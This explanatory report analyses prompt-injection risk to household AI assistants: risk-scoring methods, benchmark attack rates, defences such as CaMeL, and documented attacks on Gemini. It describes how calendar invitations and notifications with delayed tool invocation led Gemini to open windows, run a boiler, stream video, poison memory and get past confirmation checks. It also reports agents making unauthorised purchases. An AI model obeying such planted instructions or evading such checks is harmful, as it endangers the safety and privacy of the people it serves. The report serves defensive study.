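- **Safety:** switching on a boiler is moderate, opening a window that a burglar could use is severe, and a danger to life is critical.
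- **Privacy:** revealing the user's town is moderate, leaking calendar events is severe, and leaking emails or live video is critical.

Keeping the worst of the four grades is sensible for safety. Averaging them would make a threat to someone's life look milder because it cost that person no money.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack.

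**Likelihood scores for a typical attack through an invitation**

| Factor | What earns 3 | What earns 0 | This attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised groups own | 3: a laptop |
| Expertise | Little knowledge of computers | A team of data scientists | 2: a computing graduate |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3: any time |
| Knowledge of the target | None, or public information | How the assistant works internally | 2: the user's email address |
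| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3: less than a day |
| Victim's involvement | None | Extensive, such as typing in personal details | 2: a common request, such as asking about meetings |

The six scores add up to 15, an average of 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". In that row of the matrix, the five impact grades become Low, Medium, High, Very High and Critical risk. An "unlikely" attack, with an average between 0.6 and 1.2, can't exceed Medium risk however bad its impact.

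Deleting a calendar event has a minor operational impact and a negligible impact in the other areas, so its risk is Medium. The risk of switching the lights on or off is High because the researchers give it a moderate safety impact.

The researchers rate the risk of opening a window as Critical because someone could photograph the resident through it, which they consider a critical privacy impact. They rate the safety impact, which covers burglary, as only severe, and that alone would have made the risk Very High.

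### What the 73% figure measures

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a High to Critical risk. They list four threats as Critical, two as Very High and four as High, which is ten of 14, or 71%. The 73% figure matches 11 of 15, probably because their results table has separate rows for two versions of an attack that streams video of the user.

Thirteen of the 14 threats have the same likelihood rating, so the differences in risk come almost entirely from impact. The exception is phishing, which requires the victim to hand over details such as a password. This lowers the victim's involvement score to 0 and the average likelihood score to about 2.2, which is rated only "likely".

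A "very likely" attack is rated High risk or above if its impact is moderate or worse. The 73% figure therefore means that roughly seven in ten of the listed threats were at least as serious as switching someone's lights on or off. The figure depends heavily on which threats the researchers chose to list, and adding a dozen harmless pranks would lower it without making anyone safer. It doesn't mean that 73% of attacks on assistants cause serious harm.

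### When the deleted event is dialysis

The rating for deleted events assumes that the user can reschedule. That is reasonable for a lunch but not for dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed and which most patients need three times a week. Fotheringham, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Hospitalization and mortality following non-attendance for hemodialysis*, analysed 3.8 million sessions among 9,397 patients in 15 European countries. Patients died at a rate of 51.9 per 100 patient-years between a missed session and the next scheduled one, compared with 4.86 among those who attended. That works out at between three and four deaths per 1,000 missed sessions.

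Missing the first session after the weekly two-day break carried about twice the risk of death as missing the second session of the week.

These figures do not prove that a missed session raises the risk of death tenfold, because some patients may have stayed away when they were already seriously ill. The analysis excluded anyone who was admitted to hospital or died on the day of the missed session, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Deleting a calendar entry also doesn't cancel the session. Someone who goes to the same clinic every Monday, Wednesday and Friday will probably go anyway, and the clinic may call if they don't. A deleted entry is more likely to make a patient miss a single scan they have waited months for.

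In a demonstration by Nassi and colleagues, the assistant deleted a random upcoming calendar event. For someone with three dialysis sessions a week in their calendar, that event could easily be one of them. Missing a session can endanger life, which is a critical safety impact on the scale that Nassi and colleagues use. If the deletion makes the patient miss the session, the attack's risk rises from Medium to Critical, even though its likelihood score stays at 2.5.

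Rating the risk of deleting each calendar event would be better than giving all deletions the same rating, but it is hard to automate. An entry may contain only "Dr Patel, 9:00", which could be a routine check-up or the start of chemotherapy. Apple's risk labels for Siri depend on the kind of action, so they presumably miss such differences too, unless other parts of Apple's risk evaluation account for them.

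### "Very likely" means easy

The six likelihood factors measure how easy an attack is. They leave out the attacker's motive and the chance of getting caught, so they are a poor guide to how often people attempt it. By the same scoring, throwing a brick through a neighbour's window would average about 2.8, since it needs no training or preparation and the thrower only has to know the address. That would count as "very likely", but most windows stay intact for decades.

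Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have rarely occurred outside research, and list this among the reasons why the industry tends to underestimate them. They have a point, because an attacker in another country can send the same invitation to thousands of people with almost no extra effort. An easy attack that nobody uses today could therefore become common within weeks. Knowing how easy an attack is helps a designer decide what to fix first, but a user who reads "very likely" will reasonably take it as a forecast.

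Averaging the factors is also a problem because high scores can offset an obstacle. An attack that is possible only once a year but scores 3 on every other factor would average 2.5, the same as an invitation attack that works any day. Multiplying the factors, or capping the result at the lowest score, would give such an obstacle more weight.

The method also can't score accidents, because it bases likelihood on factors such as an attacker's equipment and expertise. If the model cancels a meeting with the wrong Anna, there is no attacker to rate. The impact scale would still work, but the likelihood would have to come from tests or from records of how often the assistant makes such mistakes.

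### Singapore's alternative

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses a broader definition, in which likelihood is the probability that the risk becomes reality, whether through an attack or a mistake. Likelihood rises when an agent plans its own steps, handles complex tasks or has access to outside systems that may contain hostile text. IMDA judges impact by how much error the situation tolerates, how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are reversible.

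This framework suits household assistants better in some respects, although IMDA wrote it for organisations. It covers mistakes, such as a misheard sentence, as well as attacks, such as a hostile calendar invitation. It also considers the situation, so it can distinguish a dialysis session from a lunch. Yet IMDA also assumes that calendar changes are easy to reverse. Its example of an easily corrected action is scheduling meetings, because the agent can simply reschedule them. Elsewhere, IMDA warns that wrong medical appointments may affect a patient's health.

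The framework has no formula, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same assistant. With Nassi and colleagues' method, a critic can at least find the grade they disagree with and recalculate the result.

Dayos, a company in IMDA's framework that automates office software, used similar questions to decide what its agent may do. It assessed each type of IT support request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new permissions.

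Under a household risk analysis, the assistant might be free to switch lights, need approval to move a medical appointment, and have no access to door locks or alarms. Google already blocks Gemini from unlocking doors. Human review would be harder to rely on at home, where the only available reviewer may be asleep or ill.

### Harm from several actions together

A burglar with access to someone's assistant could check the calendar, which might show when the family will be away. If no trip is planned, the burglar could add a false event that lures them out for an evening. The burglar would then need the alarm off and a door or window open. Nassi and colleagues rate stealing calendar events as Very High, adding or deleting events as Medium, and opening a window as Critical. They don't rate the whole sequence, although they list burglars among the possible attackers.

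Rating each action separately doesn't show how much harm they could do together. An open window is usually harmless while the family is home, and stolen holiday dates are of little use to a burglar who can't get in. But a burglar who has the dates and an open window can enter unnoticed while the family is away.

The sequence is also harder to carry out than any one step, because every step must succeed and someone must go to the house. If three steps each worked half the time, independently, all three would work one time in eight. But the steps may not be independent, because if the same assistant controls the calendar, alarm and windows, an attacker who hijacks it once may be able to trigger several actions.

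The car standard offers a way to analyse this because it requires engineers to trace the attacks that could bring about each threat, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). Nassi and colleagues map the routes from an invitation to each outcome, but they treat the open window as an outcome in itself. If an analyst instead defined the threat as "burglary of an empty house", reading the calendar and opening the window would become steps towards it, and the analyst could see that protecting either action might prevent the burglary.

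Combinations can also arise by accident. If an assistant mistakenly adds a two-week holiday to the calendar, and the owner has set the heating to turn down during holidays, the house will cool with people still in it. If the assistant deletes the record of a dose the user has already taken, the medication app could send another reminder and the user could take a second dose. IMDA describes the same pattern in business, where an agent's invented inventory figure can lead to excessive orders further along the supply chain.

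IMDA recommends finding such connections in advance through taint tracing, which maps every route untrusted data can take through a system. For a home, the map would have to include automations the owner set up years ago and may have forgotten. It would go out of date whenever someone added a device.

Checking each action separately can miss these combinations, because reading the calendar, turning off an alarm and opening a window are all ordinary requests. Software could flag suspicious sequences, such as an alarm being turned off shortly before a door unlocks in an empty house. But many families do this to let in a cleaner, and the software would need data on where everyone is to detect that the house is empty.

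## Tests on simulated assistants: attack rates and defences

Nassi and colleagues' risk scores depend on how much skill and equipment an attacker needs, but not on how often an assistant obeys the planted text. Researchers measure that rate on simulated assistants, where unlocking the front door only changes a value in a program, so they can repeat an attack thousands of times without endangering anyone. They also count how often an assistant gets a harmless request wrong there.

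### How a simulated test works

Many researchers use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of fake accounts with invented data. One of its four environments is a workspace with an email inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. An agent can read or change these through 24 functions.

A test starts with a user task, such as summarising the appointments on a certain day. The researchers then plant an instruction, for example to email a security code to the attacker, in text that a stranger could realistically have written, such as an event description. The agent comes across the planted text while working on the user's task.

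Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the changes to the accounts. It scores separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both scores are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but be useless. The researchers also run every task without an attack to measure how much a defence interferes with normal use. They avoid using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

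Code can also score a result incorrectly. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked for one hotel and a planted review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo's code counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), published a few months before AgentDojo, used a simpler test. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. One instruction told the agent to unlock the front door, and another to email the user's medical records to the attacker. Each case began just after the agent had received the planted text, and the researchers checked what it did next. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed the attacker in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a sentence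 telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 with extra training in calling functions obeyed in about 7%.

AgentDojo pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 attack cases. In 2024, the main attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when the planted text addressed the model and the user by their correct names. With a wrong name, the rate fell to about 23%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often attempted the attacker's task but failed to complete it.

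### Attack rates for the models of 2026

Developers now publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some results come from Gray Swan, a security company that gathers attacks through public competitions. The paper on one competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors at OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the British and American government bodies that test AI.

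OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, take over a system or spend money. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Gray Swan results for two Claude models.

**Success rates of indirect prompt injection, 2026**

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
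| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser tests | 0 of 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker, average | 3.77% | OpenAI |
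| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, average | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The newer models are more capable and harder to hijack, so the 2024 pattern of more capable models being easier to hijack no longer holds in general. It may survive in a weak form, because slightly more of OpenAI's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the less capable Luna, at 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark.

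Astra's 0.21% probably makes it look safer than it is, because OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and uses the same type of attack in this test. The Gray Swan figures are more informative because the attacks come from outside the company, although the tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may not have used the same selection of attacks. Opus 5's zero is impressive, but by the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

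None of these figures covers Siri or Gemini. Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack rates, according to VentureBeat. A rate for the model alone would also be incomplete, since the assistant's other safeguards may stop an attack that succeeds against the model. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a break-in at someone's home.

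### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose that an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's tests of an older Claude model, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with 100 attempts this rose to 63%. The 63% figure matches the calculation above only by coincidence. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

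The measured rates rise more slowly because all the attempts in a scenario face the same model and the same task. If the model recognises a planted request for a password in one wording, it will probably recognise it in many others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate would then be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and improve the next attempt.

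Almost anyone would notice 100 strange invitations, so an attacker is more likely to send one invitation to many people. If 100,000 assistants read it and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about 1,000 successes. That average holds whether or not the cases are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model, one wording may work in thousands of homes and another in none.

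### Overheard speech and missing devices

Home assistants may also have microphones and cameras, which pick up a lot of speech and text that nobody meant as a command. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell such input from real commands. The benchmark has 19 scenarios, two of which are still images that only test whether a room is occupied. For the other 17, the researchers acted out and filmed short scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each scene came with a possible action, such as turning off a light or raising an emergency alert, and the assistant had to carry it out, block it or ask the user. Acting was wrong in 14 scenes, for example when the apparent command came from the television or from one resident talking to another. It was right in the other three, which showed two clearly addressed commands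 and a real fall.

The researchers compared conventional detectors, which react to wake words, body poses and words on a screen, with AI models that interpret video and sound. They worked out what each detector would do if it always reacted to its cue, without running any of them. The detectors would have acted in all 17 scenes, responding to the fall but also following instructions from the television.

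The AI models mostly did the opposite. With a minimal prompt, a model that saw only the video never acted wrongly, but it carried out neither command and missed the fall. Giving a video model a transcript of the speech made it less safe, because it still missed all three genuine cases and acted wrongly in four of the other 14 scenes. Another model, which processed sound directly, asked the user in most scenes. When the researchers repeated the test five times, it changed its decision in 16 of 17 scenes, so its apparent caution was closer to guessing.

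Only one of the nine arrangements of AI models carried out any of the three correct actions, and none caught the fall. A program that always refused would have been right in 14 of 17 scenes (82%), and none of the nine did better. Reporting only a low rate of unsafe actions would have hidden this failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a physical sensor to detect possible falls and an AI model to filter out false alarms, but they have not built this. Their sample is tiny, and the models in commercial assistants may do better.

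Device control can also fail when it is clear who is speaking and nobody is attacking. HomeBench, a test with 100 simulated homes and more than 170,000 instructions, includes many requests that the assistant cannot fulfil, according to *SCENIC* (2026). The model receives a list of each room's devices, with their current settings and permitted ranges. It must return an error if the user asks for something that isn't there, as the sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) shows. Some instructions mix valid and invalid parts. If a user asks to turn off the bedroom light and the balcony heater, but the home has no balcony heater, the model should turn off the light and report an error for the heater. Turning off a different heater instead could be dangerous in winter.

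Benchmarks that followed HomeBench test more than single commands. *SMH-Bench* (2026) lists one that simulates how a home changes over time and others that cover abnormal or unsafe situations. *SmartBench* (2026) tested whether 13 models could recognise abnormal device states in 4,400 cases. Most did poorly, and even models that detected a problem often failed to explain its cause. An assistant with this weakness is unlikely to detect that its own earlier mistake left the heating off.

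Agents that work through the screen, as Gemini can on some Android phones, can go wrong in other ways. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace apps for email, messaging and sales, on computers rather than phones. The instructions were ambiguous and the apps contained similar-looking items, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or message, in 18.8% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%.

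OpenAI then gave the models the written policy that its users get by default, which sets out when to stop and ask the user for approval. The rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because the model can fail to follow written instructions.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

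The simplest defence against injections is spotlighting, which means putting markers around untrusted text. Apple lets developers do this. Microsoft combines spotlighting with filters that look for attacks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting adds almost no overhead, but the model may still follow injected instructions despite the markers.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested markers and three other defences on GPT-4o. A classifier and a limit on which functions the agent could call were the two that cut the attack success rate to about 8%. The classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmless or hostile, stopped the agent whenever it suspected an injection. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

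Newer classifiers can work much better, but results depend on their design. *CT0* (2026) compares several guards for an agent on a small set of AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks. A simple filter that searched for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 18 of 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter.

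Anthropic tested the safeguards around its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time without the safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that Meta cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75% by combining a classifier with a second model that audits the agent.

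A defence that works well on one benchmark may work less well on new tasks. Meta SecAlign let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo but 9.0% on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more changeable tasks and different attacks. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence also succeed more often than those who use a fixed set of attacks.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Designers can also limit what the model is able to do if it obeys a hostile text. In AgentDojo's function limit, a simple version of this defence, GPT-4o chose the functions it would need before reading any untrusted text, and the software disabled the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could read them but not send any. The limit cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

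The method worked partly because many user tasks only required reading, whereas the attacker's goal required a change. In 17% of cases, the functions needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The method also fails if the agent can't know in advance which functions it needs. If the injected text stays in the prompt, an attacker could also use it to have the agent wait until a later request brings back the right function.

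*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six stricter designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

In the simplest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. It can handle "turn off the lights" but can't answer "what's on my calendar?". In a design called plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of steps before it sees any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A calendar invitation containing malicious instructions can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

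Another design splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call functions but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that cannot call functions. Willison proposed this in 2023, and Google DeepMind built on it in a system called CaMeL.

### CaMeL on a calendar-and-lock request

Take a hypothetical assistant that is allowed to unlock doors. Its owner says, "Check when the cleaner is coming today and unlock the front door at that time." The calendar contains an invitation from the cleaner and another from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to turn off the alarm. CaMeL would handle the request in roughly this way, based on the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

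1. The privileged model receives only the owner's request. It writes a short program with three steps, which are to read today's events, find the cleaner's arrival time in them, and schedule the front door to unlock at that time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the events and attaches labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. An event description that the owner wrote counts as trusted, and one that somebody else wrote does not.
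3. The quarantined model reads the events and returns the arrival time. The stranger's instruction may fool this model, but it has no access to the alarm. The program accepts only a time from it, so it can't pass an instruction back to the privileged model either.
4. Before the lock command runs, the interpreter applies a security rule to the function, its values and their labels. "Front door" came from the owner, but the time came from the cleaner's invitation. The rule then allows or denies the command.

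The safeguard is deterministic. The program contains no step that turns off the alarm, so the alarm stays on even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction in the stranger's text.

Several teams have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Progent, a more permissive defence, but the agent completed 82.1% of ordinary tasks.

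*SecureClaw* and *Kairos* both present rival defences, so their authors had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension to CaMeL and presumably wanted it to do well. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, they completed only 49 of 97 tasks, even without attacks. In 22 tasks, the program didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's security rules caused most of the other failures.

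One drawback of CaMeL is that its privileged model must write code for data it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a calendar entry before deciding how to handle it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the agent performs badly unless developers document in advance what format each function returns. Writing this documentation is a modest, one-time job. Requests like "do what the landlord's email asks" are harder to handle because the plan depends on the untrusted text.

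Many household requests are simpler than AgentDojo's tasks, which can need up to 18 function calls. Turning down the heating takes one call and doesn't involve reading text from strangers, so CaMeL should rarely interfere with such requests. Stronger models would probably also write better programs. The published completion rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often CaMeL would stop a home assistant from completing a task, but they explain why a company might hesitate to put a general assistant under such strict control.

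### When a stranger's text supplies the time

CaMeL prevents the invitation from adding an action, but the owner wanted the invitation to supply the time. If a burglar sends a false invitation in the cleaner's name, the quarantined model may return 3 a.m. That is a valid time, so the program will use it as the owner requested. Apple calls this type of attack data poisoning.

The same problem arises with addresses. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to it. An attacker who can post in the channel could supply a different address, and the program would send the message there without departing from its plan. Checking that the value is formatted as an email address would not prevent this.

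Under a strict security rule, the assistant could unlock the door only at times given by the owner. This would stop the burglar, but it would also block the genuine cleaner's invitation. Under a looser rule, the assistant could also accept times from invitations sent by the owner's contacts, which would let in the cleaner and anyone who had taken over the cleaner's account. Most households would depend on the manufacturer to choose the rule.

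Limits on the values an assistant can set are useful when the normal range is narrow. A rule could allow scheduled unlocking only between 9am and 5pm, whatever the invitation contained. Another could block any thermostat setting below 16 degrees. Such limits work less well for addresses, since a wrong address looks much like a right one, and they are little help with free text such as the body of an email.

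Some rules concern the whole plan rather than a single value. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks a program before any of it runs and can require one action to come before or after another. A household could use it to require that any plan that turns off the alarm for the cleaner also turns it back on. In a simulated security office, the extension caught all seven of the researchers' unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed six of the seven so that CaMeL could not catch them, so the comparison shows what the extension adds rather than how often such plans occur.

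The extension can't decide in advance whether to trust the cleaner's time, because it usually can't determine who wrote an event until the program has fetched it. It treats such values as untrusted and leaves the final check until the program runs. The assistant could then ask the owner to approve the unlocking, showing both the time and the sender's address. Without those details, a request to "unlock the front door for the cleaner" would look the same whether the invitation came from the cleaner or a burglar.

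## Attacks demonstrated on real assistants

Testing an attack on the finished product is the surest way to find out whether it can get past all of a commercial assistant's safeguards. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues, whose risk ratings for Gemini appeared earlier, attacked Gemini on the web, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts, so only their own data and surroundings were affected.

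The 14 attack scenarios fall into five classes, which differ in what the planted text can affect.

**Attack scenarios against Gemini, 2025 (italics mark those without a new demonstration)**

| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's replies in one conversation | Abusive speech, spam, *phishing* |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Saves false information that affects later conversations | *Disinformation* |
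| Tool misuse | Misuses other functions of the component that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different component of Gemini | Opening windows, turning on the boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, stealing meeting titles, stealing emails, *a worm* |

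The paper mentions 14 demonstrations but describes new ones for only 11 scenarios. For phishing, the researchers argue that a link in their spam demonstration could instead have led to a page that collects passwords. The worm would use the email theft to find new addresses and send itself to them. The researchers did not repeat the disinformation attack because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown that planted text could alter Gemini's memory.

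### From an invitation to an open window

The attacks on the home devices went through four stages:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini fetches them, and the title enters the conversation.
3. Gemini answers, and no device moves yet. The planted text tells the model to wait for the user's next message.
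4. The user replies with something polite, such as "thanks". The model treats this as its signal and sends a command to Google Home, and the window opens.

The first stage depends on the user's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The strictest setting would stop most strangers, but Nassi and colleagues doubt that many people change the default. They also point out that some likely attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, are already known senders.

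Google had tried to prevent one part of Gemini from hijacking another. Gemini divides its work between sub-agents, each with its own functions, such as one for the calendar and one for Google Home. Only a central model called the orchestrator, which plans the work, can start a sub-agent. Each sub-agent keeps its working text private and passes only its answer to the orchestrator. The calendar sub-agent therefore can't turn on the boiler, even if an invitation contains instructions to do so.

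The attack reached the orchestrator through the calendar sub-agent's answer. Users who ask about their events want to know the titles, so the sub-agent has to pass them on. The orchestrator, which can start every other sub-agent, then reads the attacker's title. CaMeL, the two-model design described earlier, avoids this because its privileged model never reads untrusted text.

Waiting for the user's reply defeated a second safeguard. Google already stopped planted text from immediately starting an unrelated sub-agent, according to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a SafeBreach follow-up by Or Yair, one of the three researchers. A command that follows a new user message presumably looks more like something the user wanted. Rehberger had published this technique, called delayed tool invocation, before the Gemini study.

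Deleting an event did not require a second sub-agent, since the calendar sub-agent can both read and delete events.

### What happened in the calendar and the home

Nassi and colleagues sent calendar invitations that made Gemini delete an upcoming event at random in one demonstration and add an event in another. In others, Gemini read out the user's events and, after the user thanked it, turned on the boiler, switched on the lights or opened the windows, depending on the invitation. The researchers note that someone who is away might not discover a running boiler for hours or days.

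On Android phones, the planted text could also make Gemini open other apps. The researchers used this to make a phone join a Zoom meeting that streamed video of the user, and to estimate the phone's location from its internet address. In another demonstration, the phone's browser sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website.

In one of the nastiest attacks, which required no write access, Google Assistant read out an invented diagnosis, supposedly from the user's doctor, followed by abuse and a wish that the user would die.

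The researchers recorded videos of the attacks but did not publish success rates, so it is unclear how many attempts it took to open the window. In place of the instructions for the lights, the paper repeats those for the window, presumably by mistake, so the recording is the main evidence for that attack. These gaps matter less than they would in a study of reliability, because a single success is enough to show that Gemini's safeguards could fail.

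### Google's repairs

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop and release fixes, and met the researchers online on 6 March. On 26 June, Google asked them to include its response in their paper. They presented the work in August at Black Hat, a security conference, well after the 90 days had passed.

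By then, Google had made Gemini ask before taking sensitive actions such as controlling devices or opening links, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025). Google had also improved its classifiers and its detection of suspicious links. It tested the changes internally by rerunning the researchers' attacks along with many variations.

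Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", but the paper's subtitle calls the attacks practical and dangerous. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, also uses the word "practical". On their project website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair say people believe attacks on AI are exotic because of a decade of research on fooling image-recognition systems. Those attacks typically required inside access to the model, expensive computers and rare expertise, while the attack on Gemini required only an invitation.

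The researchers have the better argument, because their attack turned on a boiler. Google said in its longer statement that their work "helped us spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Calling the attack "theoretical" is defensible only if the word means that Google knew of no victims.

### How much risk remained

Nassi and colleagues estimate that five defences they proposed would reduce the risk of every threat to between Very Low and Medium. The open window would be a Medium risk, the boiler and lights Low, and a deleted event Very Low. They forecast these ratings with their scoring method and did not test Google's repairs.

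One of the five safeguards would compare what Gemini does with and without the outside text, and ask the user whenever the results differ. Another would require confirmation for actions that involve outside data. The researchers estimate that getting past all five would take advanced expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months of preparation.

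The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the scores. With the defences in place, the six likelihood factors average about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If the attacker needed less than a month to prepare, the average would rise to 1.33. All six threats the researchers rate as Medium, including the open window, would then become High.

Some of the proposed defences also look weaker than the forecast implies. The researchers recommend that sub-agents share only their output with the orchestrator and never start one another, but Gemini already followed both rules when they attacked it. They also recommend limiting how many sub-agents can run in one step, but the delayed attack might still work because Gemini reads the calendar in one step and operates the window in the next. Asking users to confirm actions is more promising, provided they know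 what they are approving.

### A "yes" to the wrong question

On 17 August 2025, within two weeks of the Black Hat talk, Yair reported to Google a way around the new confirmations. This time, the planted text arrived in a message notification on an Android phone, which could come from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages or any other app with notifications. The user had to ask Gemini to read their notifications and then say "yes" to what sounded like a harmless question. Yair again got Gemini to open windows and control the boiler and lights.

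After Google's first fix, Gemini refused every time Yair tried the original technique of making it act on a later "yes" or "thanks". Yair inferred that a security check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether "yes" made sense as permission. The new attack made Gemini include a real request for permission in a form the user would not hear or understand. The user thought they were answering something else, but the software treated their reply as consent to open the window.

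A confirmation protects users only if the question they hear is the one the software records. A mismatch is a serious problem for voice assistants because users may be unable to check the screen, for example while driving.

Unlike the calendar attack, the notification attack also had effects that outlasted the conversation. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Because the memory belongs to the user's Google account, the false name would carry over to their tablet or smart speaker. A wrong name is mostly a nuisance, but a false statement about an allergy or a medication could be dangerous if Gemini relied on it later.

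The attacker could also make Gemini announce a fake message and attribute it to one of the user's real contacts. They didn't need to know the contact's name, because Gemini could take it from another notification. A user who hears that their daughter has cancelled a lift to the clinic would probably stay at home, even though the calendar still shows the appointment.

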